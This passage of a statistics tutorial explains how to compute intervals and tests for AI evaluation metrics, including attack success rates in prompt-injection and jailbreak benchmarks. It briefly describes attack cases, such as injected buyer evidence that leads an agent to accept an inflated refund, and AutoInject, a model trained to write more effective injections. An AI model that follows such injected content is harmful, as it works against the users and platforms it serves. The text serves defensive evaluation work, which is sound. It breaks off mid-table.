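| 1,000 | ±0.009 | ±0.043 | ±0.024 |
| 2,500 | ±0.006 | ±0.027 | ±0.013 |

Newer methods give narrower guaranteed intervals, but according to Owen these are still much wider than intervals based on the normal approximation. For a utility score, the guarantee usually doesn't justify the extra width. A guaranteed interval makes more sense when a decision depends on utility staying above a fixed minimum and thousands of tasks are available. It is least useful for raw BERTScore, whose values span so little of the scale that a half-width of 0.027 could hide a serious loss.

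### A complete protocol for ROUGE

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes its bootstrap in enough detail to repeat it. The researchers studied a model that summarises hospital records and stores a vector for each one. Someone with access to the vectors might infer private facts about the patients, so the researchers trained the model to remove information about the patient's recorded race from one type of vector. They used ROUGE to check whether the summaries remained useful.

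Their procedure for ROUGE was as follows:

- They fixed a test set of 2,500 records, with 500 from each of five recorded race groups.
- The model wrote one summary per record, always choosing the most probable next token, with the same settings for every version of the model.
- They calculated the ROUGE F1 score of each summary against the text in the patient's record.
- They drew 10,000 resamples of 2,500 scores and calculated the mean of each.
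- They reported the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and used the same resampled records for both models when comparing two of them.

The selected version of the defence had a mean ROUGE-L of 14.54 (interval 14.19 to 14.86) on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning without the defence scored 14.90 (14.55 to 15.24). The strongest setting of the defence reduced the score to 7.24, a drop far too large to be sampling error.

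The percentile method is reasonable here because, with 2,500 records, its interval is less than 0.1% narrower than the t-interval. The reported interval implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. With 100 records, the interval would have been about ±1.7 points, several times the difference between the selected version and ordinary fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues resampled whole patients when they measured how well an attacker could infer race, but resampled single records for ROUGE. Some patients may have several records in the test set, and if summaries for the same patient tend to have similar scores, the ROUGE interval is too narrow. They also reported mean BERTScores of 0.744 for the selected version and 0.752 for a version trained with the defence's strength set to zero, but gave no intervals. The same resampling would have shown how precise each mean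 was.

### What the bootstrap holds fixed

The bootstrap resamples scores that have already been computed, so its intervals don't account for variation from new references, a different embedding model or newly generated summaries. An interval for mean BERTScore therefore applies only to the embedding model and reference-writing conventions used. If another embedding model would raise every score by 0.05, the existing scores would not show the shift.

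Liu and colleagues limited summaries to 256 tokens, while the reference texts in the original dataset averaged 564 tokens, as counted by a different tokenizer. The limit probably lowers recall for many records, but it does not widen the bootstrap interval because it applies in every resample.

When a model samples its words at random and writes one summary per document, some summaries are better than others by luck. This luck adds to the spread of the scores, so the interval already accounts for it when the question is how the system will do on new documents. But the evaluator can't tell how much of the spread comes from the documents and how much from the model's random sampling. Generating several summaries per document and averaging their scores before resampling the documents would reduce the spread due to sampling.

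The same reasoning applies to references if a different person writes each one independently. It fails when the references share a style, or when the evaluation reuses one small set of them for many summaries. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2021) used a dataset of 100 texts, each with 11 human references and 17 machine summaries. They calculated bootstrap intervals for the correlation between BERTScore and expert ratings, first with the references fixed and then also resampling the 11 references for each text. Resampling the references widened the interval by 40% for relevance and 17% for coherence, but only about 3% for consistency.

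These intervals are for a correlation, so the percentages don't carry over to a mean BERTScore. With several references, BERTScore keeps the highest score, and a resample of 11 references contains only about seven different ones on average, so resampling references tends to lower the scores as well as make them more variable. An evaluator with several references per document could instead score the summaries against each one separately and report how much the mean changes. An evaluator with only one reference per document would have to commission more to measure that variation.

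## Related attacks, judge errors and other uncertainty the formulas miss

The intervals so far assume that trials are independent and verdicts are correct. Many security benchmarks break both assumptions. They contain several attacks built from the same document or task, which can make a binomial interval several times too narrow, and their judges make errors that more trials don't average out.

### Attacks that share a document

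Suppose the summariser's 100 trials came from only ten documents, each tested with ten different injections. Almost any injection might work in a document that already contains a list of instructions, while all ten might fail in a plain one. If nine injections fail in one document, the tenth will probably fail too, so that trial adds little information.

The correlation ρ between trials from the same case measures this similarity. It is 0 when two trials from one case are no more alike than two from different cases, and 1 when all trials in a case have the same result. With m trials per case, the correlation multiplies the variance of the ASR by

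design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula holds because the variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair of terms. Each trial contributes its own variance, plus ρ times that amount for each of the m − 1 other trials in its case. The name comes from survey statistics, where interviewing several people in one household causes the same problem.

Dividing n by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With ten injections per document and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 100 trials on ten documents are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. Adding more injections per document hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed the number of documents divided by ρ, which is about 33 here. Twenty documents with five injections each would be equivalent to about 45 independent trials, and a hundred documents with one injection each would be equivalent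 to 100.

Evaluators rarely know ρ, but they can estimate the standard error directly from the results for each case:

clustered standard error = √(Σ (k_c − m_c p̂)²) / n

Here k_c is the number of successes in case c, m_c is its number of trials, and p̂ is the overall success rate. When trials within a case succeed or fail together, their deviations from p̂ add up, which makes the standard error larger than if the trials were independent and their deviations tended to cancel.

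The case bootstrap uses the same resampling algorithm as for mean scores, but it draws whole cases and keeps all their trials. Suppose the 12 successful injections were in only three of the ten documents:

```python
import numpy as np

k = np.array([6, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0])   # successes per document
m = np.full(10, 10)                            # trials per document
p = k.sum() / m.sum()
se = np.sqrt(np.sum((k - m * p) ** 2)) / m.sum()    # 0.0645

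rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
pick = rng.integers(0, len(k), size=(10_000, len(k)))
rates = k[pick].sum(axis=1) / m[pick].sum(axis=1)
lower, upper = np.quantile(rates, [0.025, 0.975])   # about 0 and 0.26
```

| Method | 95% interval for 12 of 100 |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, ignoring the documents | 6.4% to 20.0% |
| Clustered standard error with t multiplier | −2.6% to 26.6% |
| Case bootstrap | 0% to 26% |

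The clustered standard error is about twice the binomial one. But ten documents are too few for either method to work well, since the ASR can't be negative and a true rate of 0% would contradict the 12 observed successes.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated benchmarks with groups of related questions. In small datasets, intervals based on these standard errors contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level. One likely reason is that each group supplies only one deviation to the formula, so a few groups give an unstable estimate of the spread.

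The researchers instead propose a Bayesian model in which each case has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). The overall rate is θ, d controls how much the cases differ, and the correlation ρ is 1/(d + 1). Their program draws many combinations of θ and d from a prior, weights each by the probability of the observed counts, and computes the interval from the weighted values of θ. Of the methods they compared, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size. However, the simulated data again came from the method's own model and prior, which favours it.

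### Seven thousand trials from ninety cases

*Beyond Instruction Override* gives an example of clustering in a real benchmark. The benchmark contains 90 cases in which an agent does a legitimate task using some information that an attacker controls. In one case, the agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99, and the attack succeeds if the agent accepts the buyer's figure.

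The researchers wrote up to 19 attacks per case, all aimed at the same harmful outcome, for a total of 1,433. They ran each attack once on each of five language models, for 7,165 trials. With no defence, 1,221 trials (17.0%) succeeded.

A binomial interval for those counts runs from 16.2% to 17.9%. The researchers instead resampled the 90 cases 10,000 times and obtained an interval from 13.3% to 21.1%, about 4.5 times as wide. About 360 independent trials would give an interval as wide as the resampled one, so the design effect is about 20. With an average of 80 trials per case, this implies a ρ of about 0.24. At that correlation, further attacks on the same 90 cases could not raise the effective number of trials above about 370.

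The next table compares the two kinds of interval for some of the study's defences. The binomial intervals and equivalent numbers of trials are calculated from the published results. Sandwich repeats the user's request after every tool result, and the DRIFT isolator removes suspected injections before the agent reads them.

| Defence | Successes in 7,165 | Binomial interval | Case bootstrap interval | Equivalent independent trials |
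|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,221 (17.0%) | 16.2% to 17.9% | 13.3% to 21.1% | about 360 |
| Sandwich | 745 (10.4%) | 9.7% to 11.1% | 7.2% to 13.9% | about 320 |
| DRIFT isolator | 473 (6.6%) | 6.0% to 7.2% | 4.8% to 8.5% | about 700 |
| CaMeL | 90 (1.3%) | 1.0% to 1.5% | 0.5% to 2.1% | about 750 |

The design effect changes with the defence, so an evaluator can't estimate it once on the undefended system and reuse it.

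These intervals apply to the average of the five models tested, because the bootstrap resamples cases but keeps the same models. Without a defence, the models' individual rates range from 11.1% to 23.2%, and three of the five are outside the interval for the average. The interval therefore gives little guidance about a sixth model's rate.

### Choosing the unit to resample

Some cases in *MemForm*, the study of attacks on an agent's memory, lead to several test questions about the same memory. *MemForm* resampled cases rather than questions to avoid assuming that answers to related questions were independent.

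The case bootstrap barely changes the interval when it turns out to be unnecessary. In one category, which appears to have a single question per case, GLM-5.2 gave the attacker's preferred answer to 71.8% of about 227 questions. The case bootstrap interval is 65.9% to 77.6%, and the normal approximation for independent questions gives 66.0% to 77.7%.

MemForm's cases are also related, since all 1,016 come from 235 scenarios. The interval for GLM-5.2's average over all five categories is 68.8% to 74.3%, about as wide as it would be if the categories' cases were unrelated. If a scenario that misleads the agent in one category also tends to do so in others, this interval is too narrow, and resampling whole scenarios would be better. In general, evaluators should resample trials in the largest groups that share something likely to affect success.

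If no attack succeeds, the results contain no information about ρ, and the clustered standard error fails as the bootstrap does. A cautious evaluator can then count cases instead of trials. If every attack failed in all 90 cases, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the share of cases with at least one success would be 4.0%. When every case has the same number of attacks, the ASR can't exceed that share, so the limit holds for any ρ.

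The same reasoning weakens *SecPO*'s upper limit of 0.4% after 949 failed attacks on AgentDojo. The benchmark creates these trials by combining 97 user tasks with a smaller number of attacker tasks. If trials with the same user task always had the same result, the evidence would be closer to 0 successes in 97, with an upper limit of 3.7%. The appropriate limit is probably between 0.4% and 3.7%, although trials that share an attacker task may also be correlated.

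### The same attacks again, or new ones

Resampling cases estimates how a system would do on new cases written in the same way. An evaluator may have a narrower question, for example whether a software update has made one fixed set of attacks more successful. Differences between the attacks then add no uncertainty, and the only uncertainty left comes from the randomness of the model and the judge.

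Suppose attack i has its own success probability pᵢ, and the average over the n attacks is p̄. If the runs are independent, the number of successes follows the Poisson binomial distribution, whose variance is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The term n p̄(1 − p̄) is the ordinary binomial variance. The last term, the spread of the individual probabilities, is why the binomial interval is too wide for a fixed set of attacks. It is zero only if all the attacks are equally likely to succeed.

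For example, suppose that 10 of 100 attacks succeed 90% of the time, 30 succeed 10% of the time, and 60 never succeed. The average success rate is 12%. The variance of the number of successes is 3.6 for this fixed set, compared with 10.56 from the binomial formula. The next table shows standard errors, in percentage points, when the evaluator runs every attack one or more times.

| Runs per attack | For these 100 attacks | For new attacks of the same kind | Binomial formula, counting every run |
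|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Counting five runs of the same 100 attacks as 500 trials gives a standard error that is nearly twice the correct one for that fixed set and about half the correct one for new attacks. More runs make the estimate for the fixed set very precise, but only more attacks can substantially reduce the uncertainty about new ones.

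With r runs per attack, where r is at least 2, the evaluator can estimate the standard error for the fixed set from the observed rates p̂ᵢ:

√(Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(r − 1)) / n

For an interval that applies to new attacks, the evaluator averages each attack's results into a single score and computes a t-interval or bootstrap interval from those scores, as for ROUGE-L. If the attacks come in groups, the evaluator resamples whole groups.

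If the model and the judge are deterministic, every pᵢ is 0 or 1 and repeating the fixed set gives the same ASR. *Beyond Instruction Override* approximated this by running the agents at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. But in a study of why successful jailbreaks often fail when repeated, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that some models' output still varied at temperature 0.

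### Success in one attempt, any attempt or every attempt

An attack that works half the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 99.9% of the time, and in all ten 0.1% of the time. Papers have called all three rates the ASR, but each needs its own interval.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none succeeded, so the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0 to 7.1%. With 100 responses per request, 25 of the 50 requests succeeded at least once, according to a language model judge, which gives an interval of 35.5% to 64.5%. The two results are compatible, because if each response had a 0.7% chance of success, 100 responses would include at least one success about half the time.

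The number of attempts can also affect which attack looks stronger. Against another model, Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led one that uses a fictional story by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both attacks to five responses, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer responses from that of fewer searches.

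Evaluators can't reliably calculate an any-attempt rate by putting the average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, because the formula assumes that every case is equally vulnerable and that attempts are independent. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, attacks that directly stated the attacker's goal succeeded 14.8% of the time with no defence. At that rate, three independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 38% of cases. Three different attacks of this kind did so in only 24.8%, because their successes were concentrated in the same cases.

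Monteuuis and colleagues used the opposite criterion, counting a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all of several verdicts were "harmful". Requiring ten such verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. They argue that rates based on one verdict are inflated and recommend requiring more than five verdicts.

Their data don't fully support that conclusion. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, and they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. A judge that correctly calls a harmful response harmful 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so the stricter rate may be further from the truth than the rate from one verdict. The exact size of the drop is also uncertain because at least some comparisons used only ten prompts.

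### Correcting the rate for judge errors

A judge can miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes. Its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it labels as failures.

A 2026 test compared automated judges with the majority votes of human annotators on 596 model outputs. A classifier trained for the task identified 97.4% of the harmful outputs (its recall), while three general language models prompted to act as judges identified between 6% and 65%. The choice of judge could therefore change the ASR for the same responses far more than sampling error would.

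If the true ASR is p, the expected share of trials that the judge counts as successful is

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the summariser's judge has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.98. The 12 successes it counted in 100 trials then correspond to a true rate of 0.10/0.63, or 15.9%.

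The corrected rate needs a wider interval, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If S and C stand for sensitivity and specificity, and human annotators checked n₁ successful and n₀ failed attacks, the approximate standard error is

√(q(1 − q)/n + p²S(1 − S)/n₁ + (1 − p)²C(1 − C)/n₀) / (S + C − 1)

With 100 human-checked examples of each kind, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 27%. With unlimited attacks and the same observed rate, the interval would still be about ±4.4 points. Only a larger or better human-labelled sample can reduce this remaining uncertainty. The formula assumes independent trials, so when attacks are related, the evaluator should replace q(1 − q)/n with the square of the clustered standard error.

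Low sensitivity is most misleading when the judge finds no successes. If the judge flags 0 of 100 attempts, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the share it would flag is 3.6%. If the judge has no false positives and its sensitivity is known, the upper limit on the true ASR is that figure divided by the sensitivity, which gives 5.6% for a sensitivity of 0.65 and 60% for a sensitivity of 0.06.

False positives can instead make a good defence look bad. The specialised classifier had a precision of 0.835, meaning that 83.5% of the outputs it flagged were truly harmful. Precision depends on how common harmful outputs are in the sample, so this figure doesn't apply to a test with a different ASR. If half of the 596 outputs were harmful, the figures would imply that the classifier flagged 19% of the harmless ones. In a test where only 2% of attacks truly succeed, the measured ASR would then be about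 21%. Evaluators therefore need the classifier's specificity as well as its precision.

An any-attempt rate makes false positives even more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. This is a reason for caution about the 50% ASR that Nguyen and colleagues found with 100 responses per request. Some of the responses in that experiment were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and a judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 100%.

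### When one correction isn't enough

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in the evaluation as in the human-labelled sample. A new attack or defence can change what the responses look like, which may change the error rate. In the test with 596 outputs, adding harmless text around an unchanged harmful answer reversed the language model judges' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time.

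Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme difference between judges for attacks that translate requests into less common languages. They tested 50 requests on each of three models and used three judges.

| Judge | Successes in 150 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model with a scoring guide | 4 | 2.7% |

The binomial interval is 91.5% to 98.5% for the phrase search and 0.7% to 6.7% for the language model. Allowing for the shared requests would widen both intervals, but it couldn't explain the gap between them. When the researchers read 50 final responses from one model, 31 had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. The phrase search counts these as successes because they contain no refusal. Its specificity is therefore much lower for translation attacks than for attacks whose failures usually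 end in a refusal, and an average specificity would be wrong for both.

Overall agreement with human annotators can also hide important errors. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, human annotators agreed with 97.2% of the automatic scores in a sample that included both attack results and completed tasks. If agreement were the same for attack results alone, and all the errors went in one direction, they could shift the ASR by 2.8 percentage points. That is small compared with the undefended rate of 17.0% but more than twice CaMeL's 1.3%. Evaluators who report very low rates should therefore have people check every apparent success and a sample of the apparent failures.

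Agreement between automated judges is weaker evidence. In *MemForm*, two other language models agreed with the main judge on 94.9% and 92.9% of 336 verdicts. The researchers describe this as a measure of consistency, not accuracy, because all the models could make the same mistakes.

### Attacks the test set doesn't represent

An ASR also depends on the mix of attacks in the benchmark. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, attacks on the DRIFT isolator succeeded 6.6% of the time overall. Attacks that stated the attacker's goal succeeded 2.4% of the time (case bootstrap interval 1.2% to 3.7%), while those that made a false claim about the current facts, such as the authorised refund, succeeded 12.1% of the time (8.1% to 16.6%). A benchmark with only the first kind would have produced a narrow interval and missed the defence's main weakness. Reporting a separate rate for each kind lets readers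 judge which attacks matter for their own system.

Attackers who adapt to a defence are also outside the population that the interval describes. Some defences with reported attack success rates near zero have later failed under stronger testing, so evaluators should state whether the testers knew how the defence worked and how hard they tried to defeat it.

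## Testing whether one defence is better than another

Two defences will rarely get exactly the same score, so the evaluator has to decide whether chance could explain the difference. A sound comparison uses a test or confidence interval for the difference itself and, if both defences faced the same attacks or tasks, accounts for the pairing of their results. Evaluators commonly check whether the defences' separate confidence intervals overlap, but this often gives the wrong answer.

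### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Suppose 6 of 50 attacks succeed against defence A, and none of another 50 succeed against defence B. If the defences were equally good, six successes would split this unevenly only 2.7% of the time, which is below the usual threshold of 5%. The difference is therefore statistically significant, even though the Clopper–Pearson intervals overlap (4.5% to 24.3% for A and 0% to 7.1% for B). Many readers would wrongly conclude from the overlap that the test found no real difference.

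The overlap rule is too strict because it allows for the worst error in both rates at once. For the true rates to meet where the intervals do, the test must have overestimated A's rate and underestimated B's, each by a large amount. That is much less likely than one large error. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two independent estimates each have standard error s, their difference has a standard error of 1.41s, so a difference of 2.77s is significant at the 5% level. The two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference reaches 3.92s, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006.

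Overlap is still informative in some cases. When two independent samples give intervals that don't overlap, the difference is almost always significant. When one interval contains the other defence's observed rate, the difference isn't significant by the normal approximation. With paired data, however, it can be significant even then. When the intervals overlap but neither contains the other defence's rate, they don't show whether the difference is significant. Arawjo lists reading overlapping error bars by eye as common practice in AI evaluation and notes that it "does not answer the question" of which system is best.

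### Separate samples

Fisher's exact test, named after the British statistician Ronald Fisher, suits two defences tested on separate sets of attacks. It takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how they would split if the defences were equally good. The six successes could then fall on any of the 100 trials with equal probability. The chance that all six fall among A's 50 trials is

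50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96 × 45/95 = 1.33%

The opposite split, with all six against B, is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 2.7%. In general, with s successes in total, the probability that a of them are against A is

P(a) = C(n_A, a) × C(n_B, s − a) / C(n_A + n_B, s)

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a trials from n. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over every split that is no more likely than the observed one.

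If five attacks succeed against A instead of six, the p-value rises to 0.056, so one success determines whether the difference is significant. With 50 trials per defence, five or fewer successes in total can never give a significant difference, because even the most uneven split, five against zero, is not significant. Reporting only "significant" or "not significant" hides how close the two results are.

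An interval for the difference is more informative. The statistician Robert Newcombe published a widely used one in 1998, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. If A's observed rate is p_A, with Wilson limits l_A and u_A, and B's is p_B, with limits l_B and u_B, the interval is:

lower limit = p_A − p_B − √((p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)²)

upper limit = p_A − p_B + √((u_A − p_A)² + (p_B − l_B)²)

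The difference, A's rate minus B's, is smallest when A's true rate is lower than observed and B's is higher, so the lower limit uses the distances from A's observed rate down to l_A and from B's up to u_B. Squaring and adding these distances, as for standard errors, avoids the overlap rule's mistake of allowing for both errors in full.

Bowyer and colleagues describe Newcombe's interval as hard to implement and missing from standard libraries. But the statsmodels package for Python includes it, and SciPy's Wilson limits make it easy to calculate:

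```python
from math import hypot
from scipy.stats import binomtest, fisher_exact

a, n_a, b, n_b = 6, 50, 0, 50
p_a, p_b = a / n_a, b / n_b
ci_a = binomtest(a, n_a).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
ci_b = binomtest(b, n_b).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
lower = p_a - p_b - hypot(p_a - ci_a.low, ci_b.high - p_b)   # 0.024
upper = p_a - p_b + hypot(ci_a.high - p_a, p_b - ci_b.low)   # 0.238
_, p_value = fisher_exact([[a, n_a - a], [b, n_b - b]])      # 0.027
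```

For six successes against zero, the difference is 12 percentage points, and Newcombe's interval runs from 2.4 to 23.8 points. For five against zero, the interval is 0.9 to 21.4 points, which excludes zero even though Fisher's p-value is above 0.05. Fisher's test is conservative for the same reason as the Clopper–Pearson interval, while Newcombe's interval is designed for coverage near 95% but doesn't guarantee it. As with single rates, evaluators should choose between the two methods in advance.

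Fisher's test also gives an interval for the odds ratio, which is the odds that an attack succeeds against A divided by the same odds for B. This interval has no finite upper limit when no attack succeeds against B. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, it was infinitely wide for 17% of datasets with 10 trials per system and 1.9% of those with 100. Attack success rates near zero would make this more common, so the difference in rates is a better measure for strong defences.

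### The same attacks against both defences

Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed against defence A and 10 of 100 succeed against defence B. If the evaluator used a different set of attacks for each defence, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.07 and Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 0.01 to 19.9 percentage points, so the evidence that B is better is borderline. If the evaluator ran the same 100 attacks against both defences, the evidence may be much stronger.

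The usual test for such paired results is McNemar's test, published in 1947. It ignores attacks that had the same result against both defences, because they don't favour either one. Of the rest, b attacks beat only A and c beat only B. If the defences are equally good, each of these attacks is equally likely to be in either group, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a success probability of ½, which gives the exact p-value. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models for Yiddish, calculates it in SciPy with `binomtest(b, b + c, 0.5)`.

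For example, in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method was tested on 20 problems. It solved eight that the old method got wrong and failed one that the old method got right. The accuracy gain is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points. If each method were equally likely to win a disagreement, a split of eight to one or more uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of 20/512, so the p-value is 0.039. The 11 problems on which the methods agreed affect the size of the gain but not the p-value.

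The p-value depends on how many attacks beat both defences. The next table shows four possibilities, each with 20 successful attacks against A and 10 against B.

| Beat both | Beat only A | Beat only B | McNemar p-value | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 3.4 to 16.2 points |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.041 | 1.0 to 18.6 points |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 0.076 | −0.2 to 19.8 points |
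| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.099 | −0.9 to 20.5 points |

If every attack that beats B also beats A, ten attacks beat only A, and the p-value is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or 0.002. If results against the two defences were unrelated, about two attacks would beat both, and the p-value would be close to Fisher's. Pairing helps when the same attacks tend to succeed against both defences, which is usual because some attacks are stronger than others. Readers can't tell from the two ASRs which row applies, so evaluators should also publish b and c.

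The intervals in the table use a method by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price. It adds one to each of b and c and two to the number of attacks n, then applies a normal approximation:

b′ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and c′ = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

b′ − c′ ± 1.96 × √((b′ + c′ − (b′ − c′)²)/(n + 2))

Arawjo recommends this interval for paired success-or-failure data, after simulations in which no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage even with 100 pairs. For the p-value, he recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. If five attacks beat only A and none beat only B, the exact p-value is 0.063 and the mid-p value is 0.031. The exact version guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5%, so it is safer when a security claim depends on one comparison. All these methods assume independent pairs, so related attacks again require resampling by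 case.

### AutoInject's paired tests

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses McNemar's test to compare attacks instead of defences, but the calculation is the same. Its program, AutoInject, trains a small language model to write text that makes an injected instruction more likely to work. The paper compares AutoInject with hand-written attack templates on AgentDojo. An appendix gives Wilson intervals for every ASR and tests AutoInject against the strongest template for each model.

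| Target model | Trials per attack | AutoInject | Strongest template | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 949 | 58.0% | 23.6% | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 949 | 48.0% | 20.5% | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5-nano | 949 | 11.5% | 1.6% | below 0.0001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 144 | 12.6% | 5.7% | 0.031 |

Given these p-values, the choice of trials is unlikely to explain AutoInject's lead. The comparison may still be unfair, because AutoInject could query the target up to 260 times per trial, while a template is a single fixed attempt. AgentDojo also reuses the same user tasks in many trials, so the p-values may be too small.

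The Claude results contain a discrepancy. One success in 144 trials is 0.69% and two are 1.39%, so the 1.16% ASR reported for the simplest template is impossible. The other non-zero template rates, 1.05%, 3.37% and 5.69%, are impossible too. All four match whole numbers of successes in 949 trials (11, 10, 32 and 54), so they probably describe the full benchmark instead of the 144 banking trials. AutoInject's 12.59% matches 18 successes in 143 trials, perhaps because one run was missing.

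The printed intervals, however, use 144 trials. They match 2, 2, 5 and 8 successes for the templates and 18 for AutoInject, the counts you get by multiplying each printed percentage by 144 and rounding. If the template rates come from the full benchmark, their intervals don't describe the banking trials, and the number of template successes in those trials is unknown.

McNemar's test has so few possible p-values in small samples that readers can partly reconstruct the missing counts from the reported one. An exact p-value of 0.031 fits a split of 14 to 4. With 18 successes for AutoInject, that split would mean 8 for the template, as the interval implies. But a split of 6 to 0 also gives 0.031, and would mean 12 successes for the template. Readers can't tell from the printed results which split is right, but they could have if b and c had been published.

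Chen and colleagues also compared AutoInject with a random search that used the same scoring. On Claude, the search succeeded in 11 of 144 trials (7.6%, interval 4.3% to 13.2%) and AutoInject in 18 (12.5%, interval 8.1% to 18.9%). The intervals overlap widely, and the search's interval contains AutoInject's rate. If the samples were separate, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.24. The reported McNemar p-value is 0.016, which is possible with these totals only if AutoInject succeeded in all 11 trials where the search did and in seven more.

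The pairing mattered just as much in a test on the defended model Meta-SecAlign-70B. AutoInject succeeded in 7 of 32 trials and the best template in one. The difference is significant only if AutoInject also succeeded in the template's one successful trial, so that the trials where only one attack succeeded split 6 to 0. Had AutoInject failed in that trial, the split would have been 7 to 1, with a p-value of 0.07.

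### A Bayesian comparison

Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian method to estimate the probability that one defence is better than another, which a p-value doesn't provide. For separate samples, they start from a uniform prior for each success rate and draw several thousand values from each of the resulting beta distributions. The share of draws in which defence A's rate is higher than defence B's estimates the probability that more attacks get through A. The middle 95% of the differences between the draws is a 95% credible interval for the difference in success rates.

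The probability that A has the higher attack rate is 99.4% with six successes against zero in 50 trials each, and 98.7% with five against zero. The sixth success barely changes this probability, but it moves Fisher's test across the threshold. In 1969, P. M. Altham identified a Bayesian counterpart to Fisher's test. Its priors assume that one system performs almost perfectly and the other fails almost completely, which helps explain why the test is so cautious.

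For paired results, the Bayesian model estimates the two success rates and the correlation between results on the same item. A program draws 10,000 combinations of these values from the prior and weights each by how probable it makes the observed counts of items where both systems succeeded, only one did, or neither did. Bowyer and colleagues tested this on simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, with mostly positive correlations. In the smaller datasets, normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference much less often than stated, while the Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as stated. A simpler Bayesian version that ignores the pairing was also acceptable.

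The simulated success rates again came from the Bayesian method's own prior, which favours that method. Further tests fixed one system's success rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and set the other's 0, 3 or 8 percentage points lower. The paired normal interval and the Bayesian interval had similar coverage when the two rates were equal, but the Bayesian interval had better coverage as the gap grew.

Arawjo found that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian one, controlled false positives better and ran much faster. The Bayesian method got worse above about 125 items. One likely reason is that a larger dataset rules out most combinations of rates, so few of the 10,000 draws have any weight. Bonett–Price is therefore the better default for an interval, and the Bayesian method is useful mainly for small tests whose readers want a probability.

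### Paired differences in similarity scores

ROUGE-L and BERTScore comparisons benefit from pairing too. If both versions of a summariser process the same documents, the evaluator subtracts one score from the other for each document and bootstraps the differences:

```python
diff = rouge_with_defence - rouge_without      # one value per document
resamples = rng.choice(diff, size=(10_000, len(diff)))
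lower, upper = np.quantile(resamples.mean(axis=1), [0.025, 0.975])
```

Each resample then uses the same documents for both versions. Resampling the two sets of scores separately would lose this benefit. If the scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the variance of a difference is

s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂

If the scores under each defence have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other, their paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.095. Without pairing, the figure is 0.212. Pairing therefore makes the interval less than half as wide, which is equivalent to having five times as many documents.

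Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BioMamba*, report both kinds of interval for the same data. They gave one copy of the language model Mamba2 extra training on biomedical text, then trained both that copy and the original to write parts of hospital records. They scored 500 outputs per task with ROUGE-1, which counts the single words an output shares with a reference text, and drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

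| Task | Mamba2 | BioMamba | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
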